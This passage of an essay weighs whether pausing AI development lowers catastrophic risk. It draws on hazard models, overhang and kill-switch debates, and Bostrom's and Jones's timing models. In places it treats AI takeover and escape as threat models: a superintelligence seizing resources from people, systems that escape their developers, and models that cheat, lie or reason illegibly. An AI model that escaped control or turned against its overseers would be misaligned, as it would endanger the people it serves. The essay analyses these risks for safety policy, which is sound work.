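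Grace argues that a deal with ants fails because nobody can explain it to them. If a colony could understand even a very simple agreement, such as "leave the house and we won't poison you", it could save itself and spare the owner some trouble. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger party may still prefer to take what it wants. Native Americans sold furs to Europeans for generations and still lost most of their land. A superintelligence with no concern for people would keep trading with them only while their work was worth more to it than what it could do with the land, energy and materials that keep them alive.

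Horses could still pull a cart after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from over 20 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Grace acknowledges that AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can, and people would then have less to offer an AI than ants could offer us if they could talk. But she thinks this might happen well after AI becomes very powerful, so people could remain useful for a while.

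Mutual benefit is likely to protect humans best at first, while AI still needs people to make chips and maintain power stations. That protection would become less reliable as robots took over this work. Unlike a parent's concern for a child, mutual benefit doesn't protect people who have nothing to offer in return.

### How much can the comparisons prove?

People usually choose these examples because the weaker side lost. Lists of technologies that societies held back have the same selection problem, except that here it favours the pessimists. Nobody has counted all the cases in which a more capable group met a less capable one, and it isn't obvious what such a count should include. Including rats, pet dogs and human infants, for example, would improve the average outcome for the weaker side.

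The cases also aren't independent. Gorillas, chimpanzees and ants all lost ground to the same species, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Every stronger party on the list was also produced by evolution. No known species has deliberately designed a more capable successor, so we have no record of how often that goes well.

For these reasons, the comparisons can't be used to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They are more useful for refuting the complacent assumption that something more capable than humans would naturally remain their tool. In a 2020 podcast by Russell and Woodson, Russell said nobody had offered even a plausible story of how a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent one forever. With so few precedents on either side, it seems fair to ask the people who want to build superintelligence to provide one first.

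### The chance to decline

Gorillas' ancestors produced the human line by having offspring over many generations. No ape could have known where this was leading, so none had an opportunity to refuse. In his TED talk, Russell joked about gorillas holding a meeting to discuss whether creating humans had been a good idea, and concluding that it was terrible. Their meeting came millions of years too late, but humans can discuss whether to build superintelligence before they build it.

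Russell then asked what anyone could do about the unease this comparison produces. He answered "really nothing, except stop doing AI". Supporters of a ban propose stopping, but Russell rejected it because he valued AI's benefits and wanted to continue his research. In *Human Compatible*, he accepted that if unease were people's only guide, the only plausible response would be to ban the development of general-purpose, human-level AI. He considered a ban very unlikely, partly because of the money involved and partly because progress came from mathematical ideas on whiteboards, which nobody could identify in advance. The second reason has become less persuasive since 2019 because frontier training now also requires huge numbers of chips.

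Yampolskiy is much more pessimistic about control, and compares a superintelligence that never makes a dangerous mistake to a perpetual motion machine. He still doesn't conclude that humans are doomed, because he thinks they can choose not to build it. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with narrow AI systems supplying most of the benefits, and says that "Not doing things is very easy." That is too optimistic about governments and companies that fear their rivals, but his position is consistent, because the decision whether to build superintelligence matters more if humans would be powerless afterward.

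The conquest cases give fatalists even less support, because some of the weaker peoples used their time well. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, its leaders spent decades acquiring Western weapons and industry, and no foreign power colonised the country. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Both countries could catch up after meeting the stronger side, but humans probably could not do that with a superintelligence, so they would have to prepare before meeting one.

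## Would delay lower the danger or only postpone it?

Extra years helped Japan and Ethiopia because both countries used them to prepare. Amodei applies the same test to any AI pause, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" If nobody can use the time to make superintelligence safer, a pause only postpones the danger, as the fatalist expects.

### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks the question had no good answer in 2023, because the models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do all these things, so researchers can watch them go wrong and try to learn why. He would use a slowdown for that work and for public debate about how society should use the technology.

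On this view, the valuable time for alignment research is between the arrival of the first models worth studying and the first models too dangerous to correct. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed both by about six months, leaving the time between them unchanged. But governments could also have used the pause to develop ways to verify an agreement, work that did not require powerful models.

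In his November essay, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from building AI can change, unlike the odds of a dice roll. He thinks it depends on three things that all take time: how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

Safety work would still take time even if AI systems did most of it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that at every stage developers need long enough to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. He therefore imagines restraint as a series of gates, each with a safety standard that developers must meet before moving on. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single long pause after which the race resumes as before.

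### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

To work out whether a delay helps, one has to know where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion to his model of two rival countries, separates the danger of having a powerful AI system from the danger of building a stronger one. His formula gives the hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet:

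hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the best system. The first term, h(F), is the monthly danger of operating that system, which might escape or turn against its developers on any day it runs. The second term is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on k(F), the danger of each step, and on speed, the capability gained per month. S is safety knowledge. The hazard is multiplied by exp(−S), so every 0.69 added to S halves it.

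If the monthly hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe during that period is 1 − exp(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 11%. The probability is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe can happen only once.

Suppose developers need five months to reach the next generation of AI. Operating their current systems adds 0.02 a month to H, and the development steps add 0.10 in total. H is then 0.20, which means an 18% chance of catastrophe. If the developers first pause for five months and learn nothing, the wait adds another 0.10 and the chance rises to 26%. But if safety research during the pause halves the hazard, the chance falls to 16%, including the danger of waiting.

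Delay leaves the danger unchanged only if safety research never works and all the danger comes from the steps to more advanced AI. A fatalist might believe both, perhaps because they expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone at once and think nobody can learn to prevent it. Someone who thinks existing systems are also dangerous can't say that delay makes no difference, because if safety research doesn't work, waiting with a dangerous system can make the outcome worse.

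### Halving the danger almost six times

Gan applies the formula to the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff, with its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Most of the danger comes late. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, and three-quarters of the total falls in the last three months. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. A month at 1.20 would give a 70% chance of catastrophe.)

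A regulator might want to make two promises about this takeoff. The first is that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month. The second is that AI will reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The limit is 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety research, just operating the final system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings. Gan assumes that a company using every chip for safety research would need 2.9 months per halving, or 17.2 months in all. The 18 months of takeoff and 12 months of permitted delay give the regulator 30 months.

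The company can't use every chip for safety during that time, because it would have none left to build the AI. Gan proposes that the company do only safety research for the first 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. If research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, this plan fulfills both promises. At 69%, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, though customers get nothing until the takeoff ends.

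If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises, because 5.8 halvings would take more than 30 months. If it is between 57% and 69% as productive, he doesn't know whether any plan can keep both.

The ceiling also does not guarantee a low overall risk. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would produce a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plan does much better because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who cares about the overall risk should therefore limit the total hazard as well as the monthly hazard.

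### The number nobody has measured

This example depends entirely on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan acknowledges this and treats Amodei's enthusiasm about current models as a reason for optimism rather than a number a regulator could use.

Gan bases his own number on another guess, by the AI Futures Project, which judged that a regime of careful safety checks would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which compute stands still, and calculates how productive research must be for the pause to have this effect. One month of research, with the usual 5% of compute, would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Because the calculation assumes that a year's pause would help this much, it can't settle whether pauses work, but it can show how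 much research would have to achieve.

Gan also assumes that safety research has steeply diminishing returns to compute, so that using all of a company's chips for it, instead of 5%, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. The speedup could be even smaller if safety research is limited mainly by good ideas or experienced researchers. But if AI systems become good alignment researchers, extra chips might help much more.

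It is hard to see how anyone could directly measure whether delay lowers the danger. Researchers can count how often a model cheats or lies in tests, and see whether a new training method reduces it. But to estimate how much that lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe, they would have to know how often such behaviour leads to catastrophe, and there has been none to learn from. A method might also work well on today's models and fail on more capable ones.

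The initial level of danger is also disputed, and a lower level would make the regulator's task much easier. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% instead of 75%, every hazard in the example would be about one-thirteenth as large. The regulator would then need to reduce the hazard a little over fourfold to meet the same ceiling, which would take about six months at the research productivity Gan assumes.

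### When to pause

It takes much less learning to make a pause worthwhile than to keep the hazard below a strict ceiling. Gan shows that an extra month of waiting lowers the total danger if

(share of later hazard that a month of research removes) × (hazard still ahead) > (hazard of waiting for a month).

In the five-month example, the remaining hazard is 0.20 and each month of waiting adds 0.02, so a pause helps if research removes at least about a tenth of the remaining hazard each month. At the start of Gan's takeoff, the remaining hazard is 1.386 and each month of waiting adds only 0.00235, so research would have to remove just 0.2% of the remaining hazard each month. A pause at that point would probably lower the risk even if Gan is far too optimistic about safety research.

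A pause helps less as AI gets more capable, because waiting becomes more dangerous and there is less danger left to prevent. With safety research at its usual level, a month's pause stops helping 15.9 months into the 18-month takeoff. If the company moves its capability researchers' chips to safety research, a month's pause helps until month 16.7. This calculation ignores compute growth during the pause.

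Gan's preference for an early pause is compatible with Amodei's view that 2023 was too early, because Gan's takeoff begins when AI has fully automated software engineering, long after 2023. His formula also allows for Amodei's worry that lessons from weak models might not apply to strong ones. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by then, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2 instead of month 0.

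Getting the start date slightly wrong would not matter much in that case. Starting the pause in month 9.2 leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, and starting at once leaves 30%. But waiting until the last weeks could be worse than not pausing at all. A government unsure when the most dangerous period will come should therefore probably start too early rather than too late, provided it can sustain the pause long enough.

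### The overhang objection

If chips accumulate during a pause, AI might advance much faster when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules let them. An overhang speeds up later progress only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been without the restriction.

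Tom Davidson raised this objection to Plan A in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026 by the research organisation Forethought. Under the plan, the United States and China would hold back improvements in AI software from about 2030 while building far more data centres. Davidson compares the two countries to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study the fire.

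He calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a takeoff about five times faster. A 100-fold build-up is two tenfold increases, so it makes takeoff 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. A 10,000-fold build-up makes it about 600 times faster. Gan assumes a weaker effect, with research speed only doubling when compute quadruples, but the result is still alarming:

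| Growth in compute | A one-year takeoff shrinks to (AI Futures Project's estimate) | A one-year takeoff shrinks to (Gan's assumption) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4 days |

Unused algorithms could accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies would publish even the algorithms that governments forbade them to use, so a country that broke the deal could use every banned method almost immediately. Many more companies and countries would also own enough chips to try. If a takeoff lasted a week, a government that suspected a rival of starting one might feel it had to start its own first.

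Davidson's numbers are probably too extreme, because more chips cannot speed up everything. A commenter on the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers must wait a week however much compute they have. If such waiting made up only 5% of a year's work, about 18 days, a 100-fold build-up would shorten the year's work to about 32 days, and a 10,000-fold one to about 19. That would make a one-day takeoff implausible, but governments could do little even in a month.

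Davidson recognises that how much the overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with. If a race is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. If the risk is 10% because limited compute would have prevented a runaway takeoff, a huge stock of chips could create a new danger.

The chance that the deal collapses matters just as much, and the AI Futures Project estimates a chance of about 50% that it will collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal lasts, 75% in an ordinary race, and 95% in a race after a collapse. Signing the deal then lowers the overall risk from 75% to 50%. But if the risk is 10% in an ordinary race and 50% in a race after a collapse, signing raises the overall risk from 10% to about 28%. People who think an ordinary race is fairly safe therefore have good reason to worry about a long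 pause that lets compute keep growing.

### Destroying, freezing or slowly releasing the chips

To guard against this problem, Plan A would put each country's new data centres within its rival's reach. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also describes kill switches that would let each country disable its rival's new chips if the deal broke down. These chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival. Each country would keep a separate store of chips about as large as its stock before the deal.

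Davidson doubts that this would work for three reasons. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the takeoff might be nearly over, and the cheat could copy its AI to another location before losing the data centres. The cheat might also have disabled the kill switches or sent troops to defend the buildings. He doubts most that a government would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. The threat would also have to cover chip factories and robots, which could quickly replace the data centres and would by then make up most of the physical economy.

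Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing another for cheating. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in Plan A's version of 2040 it has more than half as much compute as the United States but would have only a tenth as much if both countries fell back on their stores.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI systems weapons and the authority to use them before anyone had shown that the systems were aligned.

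He would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. This would remove most of the overhang, and governments could add chips later, whereas scrapping chips that were earning money would be very hard. But he admits two serious drawbacks. Algorithms can leak to secret projects much more easily than chips can. And with little compute, developers might have to use small, efficient models that reason in strings of numbers instead of large ones that reason in words people can read.

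Some critics of Plan A would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as its own plan, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much greater advantage if nobody else had many. Any limit on how many chips honest countries have makes hidden chips more useful in the same way.

The third possibility is to keep the chips but control how companies use them when the pause ends, as in Gan's plan for 12 months of safety research. The company has four times as much compute afterwards, but it develops AI no faster than it originally would have and uses the extra chips for safety, so the overhang helps reduce the danger. This approach requires rules that stay in force after the pause, which is also why Carlsmith prefers a series of gates. It offers no protection if the agreement collapses and everybody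 starts racing at once.

### Is a faster takeoff more dangerous?

Growing compute can also lower the risk in Gan's model. Suppose safety research achieves nothing, and a company pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, because the first system is not very dangerous. The company then has more chips, so by Gan's formulas the takeoff itself lasts about 11 months instead of 18. Spending less time with each of the later, more dangerous systems lowers the hazard by 0.201. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

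If the company pauses later, waiting adds more risk because its systems are already more dangerous. A pause that starts in month 12.8 adds as much risk as it removes, and any later pause raises the overall risk.

Gan and Davidson disagree about whether moving faster is dangerous in itself. In Gan's formula, a company that advances twice as fast doubles the monthly danger from its steps but takes them in half the time, so the total danger from the steps stays the same. The company also spends less time operating each system. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to be more dangerous overall. That would be true if doubling the speed more than doubled the monthly danger from steps, by enough to outweigh the shorter time spent operating each system. Gan acknowledges that an early pause would then be less helpful, or even harmful.

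In the five-month example, the steps and the operation of existing systems each contributed 0.10 to the total hazard. If no safety research takes place, the chance of catastrophe depends on speed as follows:

| Speed | Monthly step danger rises in proportion to speed | Monthly step danger rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18% | 18% |
| Twice as fast | 14% | 22% |
| 25 times as fast | 10% | 92% |

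A very large increase in speed can make the overhang harmful even if the monthly step danger rises only slightly more than in proportion to speed. If that danger rises with speed to the power of 1.3, going twice as fast still lowers the risk in this example, but going 25 times as fast raises it to about 23%.

Nobody has measured this relationship either, but there are good reasons to think Davidson is right about extreme speeds. People need a certain amount of time to test a model, investigate an accident or agree on a law. In a year-long takeoff, a company could finish several two-month safety tests and change its plans after each one, but in a 15-day takeoff it couldn't finish any. AI systems could speed up some of this work, but people would then have to trust those systems when they were changing fastest.

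Gan's assumption is easier to believe at more ordinary speeds, since taking 11 months instead of 18 still leaves time for tests. Gan and Davidson may both be right about their own cases, because Gan is considering a one-year pause and Davidson a build-up of three to ten years. If compute doubled every six months, a one-year pause would make takeoff about 2.6 times faster by the AI Futures Project's estimate, and a two-year pause about 7 times faster. The overhang is thus a modest problem for a short pause and potentially a very serious one for a long pause without limits on chips.

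### How a pause can make things worse

A badly managed pause can use up political will and lead time without reducing the danger. Voters and politicians who made large sacrifices for a pause that achieved nothing might refuse to support a later one that would be more useful. Carlsmith worries that clumsy restrictions could produce a backlash and turn AI safety into a partisan issue. A country a year ahead of its rival can also use that lead only once. If it pauses while its models are too weak for researchers to learn much from them, it may have no lead left when models become dangerous.

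Political will can recover from some failures, as it did after AI companies ignored the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That pause never happened, so nobody lost a job or savings because of it. A pause that did cause such losses and then collapsed might leave much more resentment.

The value of a pause depends greatly on what researchers do during it. Gan compares sending all of a company's compute to customers with moving its capability researchers' compute to safety research. At the productivity he assumes, 12 months of serving customers removes about 40% of the later hazard, because people still learn something from watching models in use, while 12 months of the added safety research removes about 89%. An inspector who checked only that nobody was training a stronger model could not distinguish the two policies.

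A simple limit on compute could waste a pause in the same way if officials could not tell safety research from capability research and restricted both. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the world carries out the ten-year plan well, 50% with a ten-year slowdown enforced by crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses by someone who helped design the plan. On these estimates, a badly run slowdown is much worse than a good one but still better than none, which is reasonable if the slowdown lasts.

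Whoever runs a pause also has to decide when to end it. Carlsmith criticises proposals to wait for something like a formal proof of safety, because he thinks the decision should depend on how quickly the danger is still falling. In Gan's model, each halving of the hazard takes the same amount of research but removes less danger than the one before. A halving lowers a 40% chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points but a 2% chance by only 1 point, while the world waits just as long for the benefits of advanced AI.

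## What would waiting cost, and how long would be worth it?

A pause would also delay the benefits of advanced AI, including any economic growth, and some people would die before those benefits arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. He expects a superintelligence that shared our goals to cure all diseases, restore old people to youthful health and help protect humanity from war and new bioweapons.

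### A simple break-even

Suppose advanced AI will either kill everyone or immediately end ordinary deaths. During a one-year delay, 0.75% of the people now alive would die. If only people now alive count, and they count equally, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points.

More exactly, if the risk is p now and would be p′ after another year of safety work, waiting saves more lives than it costs when

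p − p′ > 0.0075 × (1 − p′).

The last factor is there because AI would have saved the people who die during the wait only if it had worked. At a 50% risk, the required cut is therefore about 0.38 percentage points.

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should want a delay only if a year of research would remove three-quarters of the danger, which is a large reduction for one year. At a 10% risk, the research would have to remove about 7% of the danger, and at 50%, less than 1%. So two people who value every life equally can reach opposite conclusions about a pause because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

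The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. AI might prevent only half of all deaths, which would halve it. A slow rollout makes less difference than one might expect, because even if cures took ten years to reach patients, building AI a year later would still delay them by a year.

Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI reversed ageing, they would lose about as much future as anyone else. But if it only cured diseases, a typical person it saved might live ten more years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. The threshold would then fall to about 0.19 points.

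Medical progress during the wait would further reduce the number of deaths it causes. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then mean fewer deaths than waiting ten years does at current death rates.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the risk of killing everyone, launching at once is then better than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives,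 the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is less persuasive than it looks. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, and almost nobody would accept that. The comparison also leaves out launching later, which is the option that supporters of a pause want.

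His next model does include waiting. It recommends waiting until the risk has fallen to

(m − n)/(m + k),

where m is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, n is the rate afterwards, and k is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105. With 40 years of life left on average, m is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the rule says to launch once the risk is below 19%.

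But 2.5% is more than three times the share of people who die each year. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people are unlikely to die soon, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than Bostrom's model implies. The table compares the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same rule gives at a death rate of 0.75%.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 10% a year, 2.5% die | Risk falls 10% a year, 0.75% die | Risk falls 50% a year, 2.5% die | Risk falls 50% a year, 0.75% die |
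|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest waits in the 0.75% columns are somewhat too long, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged. If the rate had reached 1% by then, the 11-year wait would be about nine years, which is still much longer than eight months. Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore depends partly on a simplification that makes waiting look more harmful.

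Caring less about the distant future is also a reason to wait, since most of the 1,400 years are far away. In Bostrom's model, with a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately if all years count equally, but to wait 29 years if each year counts 3% less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, and when Bostrom allows for this reluctance to gamble with their lives, most waits get modestly longer. They get shorter again if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

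Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so developers should hurry to that point and pause before releasing it widely. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 5% a year until the system exists, 70% a year for about the next four months, and 25% a year for the year after that. The best plan in this scenario is to skip the five years, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

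This advice assumes that nearly all the danger comes at launch, so developers can safely keep the system while they study it. In Gan's takeoff, operating the most advanced system is very dangerous even before its wider release. Someone who worries that a system might escape from its developers should prefer to pause earlier rather than hurry to build it.

### How much is more wealth worth?

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on longer lives. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, starts with wealth instead and asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone.

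In Jones's simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year (10% divided by 1%). Jones puts the value today at about six times annual consumption. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them while being alive matters just as much.

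How soon the value reaches ten depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of AI use before stopping | 40 | 4.5 |
| Consumption by then, compared with today | 55 times | 1.6 times |
| Chance of extinction along the way | 33% | 4.4% |

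The result is extremely sensitive to γ, whose value economists dispute. When γ is 2, wealth can improve a life only up to a limit. In this example, even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now, so it could not justify more than a 14% chance of extinction.

Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. An AI that doubled everyone's lifespan without making anybody richer could justify a risk of up to 50%, if people valued the later years as much as the earlier ones. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk from an AI that helps them live longer. The case for hurrying is therefore much stronger if AI will cure ageing than if it will mainly make people rich.

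In Jones's model, society can use AI or stop, but it can't make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model so that a pause could also improve safety. Houlden later found an error in the calculations, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### Can slower progress raise the total risk?

Extinction could also come from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and advanced AI might help prevent both. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that economists often wrongly treat technological stagnation as perfectly safe. If existing technology carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and that risk never changed, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

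Faster progress can lower the total risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich enough to pay for more safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

In the model, catastrophe is certain if development stops forever, but a pause of a few years adds only a few years of exposure. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, therefore goes too far in concluding that pausing merely increases humanity's exposure to danger. The model also speeds up or slows down all technology together. In a 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of everything. A pause on frontier AI would be similarly selective, since medicine and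 other research could continue.

The draft also includes an example in which faster progress is disastrous. In that example, safety improves over time regardless of how fast technology advances, and speeding up technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Supporters of a pause similarly believe that AI alignment research and new laws take years that a faster race would not allow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that the effect of speed is ambiguous when the danger comes from the process of making discoveries rather than from the resulting technology.

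McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous compared with the other threats a superintelligence could remove, and tends to increase it otherwise. If those other threats add up to 0.1% a year, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points to avoid raising total risk.

### Counting future generations

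In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took into account everyone who might ever live. He thought delaying the settlement of space would prevent an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would prevent vastly more because no one could live after it. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

If a good future would last a billion years, starting it a year late loses a billionth of it. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Other threats might end the future during the wait, so the cut would have to be considerably larger to justify the delay.

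| What counts | Cut in AI risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Living people, at Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | 2.5 points |
| Living people, at the actual 0.75% death rate | 0.75 points |
| The same, if AI cures diseases but not ageing | 0.19 points |
| Living people and about 12 billion born over the next century | 0.3 points |
| All future generations, with 0.1% a year of other extinction risk | 0.1 points |
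| All future generations, with no other extinction risk | 0.0000001 points |

(These thresholds assume that AI would probably succeed anyway. A higher risk lowers them all.)

Bostrom's two papers are consistent because they address different questions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he deliberately considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. In the discussion below the paper, he wrote that he would not argue this is the correct moral view, but thought it might be part of one.

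One critic there objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have led to extinction long ago. Another pointed out that counting years of life leaves out other things living people want, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. A third participant defended the narrower focus, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

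Most people's views probably lie between these extremes. Someone who cares about their grandchildren's grandchildren, but not about people a million years from now, would accept a delay for a smaller cut in risk than Bostrom's 2026 model requires. But counting future generations doesn't make every pause worthwhile, because a pause that doesn't improve safety still leaves people exposed to other dangers.

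### The financial cost

Economists have published few estimates of what a pause would cost. Gan estimates the loss to an AI company's customers as a share of the value they would have received over five years, not in money. Under his plan, the company does a year of safety research before developing AI at the original pace. Customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the five-year value. The five-year loss is fairly small because later models are much more useful and the company has more chips by then. If safety research is as productive as he assumes in his main case, 7.5 months of initial research is enough and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%.

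Under most proposed pauses, customers would keep existing AI services but miss out on improvements. The wider economy could lose much more. The world produces roughly $115 trillion of goods and services a year. If advanced AI raised annual growth from 2% to 3%, a one-year delay would make later output about 1% lower, or $1.1 trillion a year at the economy's current size. If AI raised growth to 10%, the loss would be more than $8 trillion a year.

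These sums are huge, but avoiding extinction is also worth a great deal. US government agencies generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per death, lowering every American's chance of dying by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion, which is more than the country produces in a year. A pause that achieved this would be hard to reject on financial grounds. It is much less certain that a particular pause would lower the risk by a whole point, and a reduction of a hundredth of a point would be worth only $340 billion to Americans.

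### Who pays, and who decides?

People who are likely to die soon would lose the most from waiting. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, while a healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07% chance. If each cared only about their own survival, the older person might require a year's delay to cut the risk from AI by as much as 5 percentage points, while a cut of less than a tenth of a point would be enough for the younger one. Bostrom adds that sick, poor and unhappy people have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. He thinks the best launch date is earlier if their interests get extra weight, as they do in many theories of fairness.

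However, age doesn't determine people's views. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries more about being killed by AI before 65 than about missing cures it could bring.

The financial losses would fall first on AI companies and their investors. A company that followed Gan's stricter plan would have nothing to sell for about two and a half years, so it would probably need taxpayers' money to survive. People whose jobs AI would have replaced might gain from the delay.

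The people deciding how fast to go have their own reasons to hurry. If a launch succeeds, the company's leaders will get far more than an equal share of the profit and glory, while everyone shares the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Binder (2021), finds that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh argued that governments probably spend too little on preventing extinction, because most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born.

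A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but nobody has asked most people whether they accept the risks of advanced AI. Bostrom replied to a similar objection that one can work out the consequences of each choice without saying who should make it. That is a fair defence of his calculations, but it means they can't justify a company or government taking that risk on everyone else's behalf.

Officials could also wait too long. Bostrom suggests that if they are never very old or very sick, each successive group may find it sensible to postpone the launch again. By his figures, never building superintelligence would be nearly as bad for living people as extinction, since they would get 40 years instead of 1,400. A pause with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would therefore have to cut the risk of extinction by almost 5 percentage points just to make up for that chance. Someone who wants a pause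 mainly for the sake of people now alive should insist on a clear way to end it, which the MIRI draft lacks.

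## If AI is not slowed, can preparation still change the outcome?

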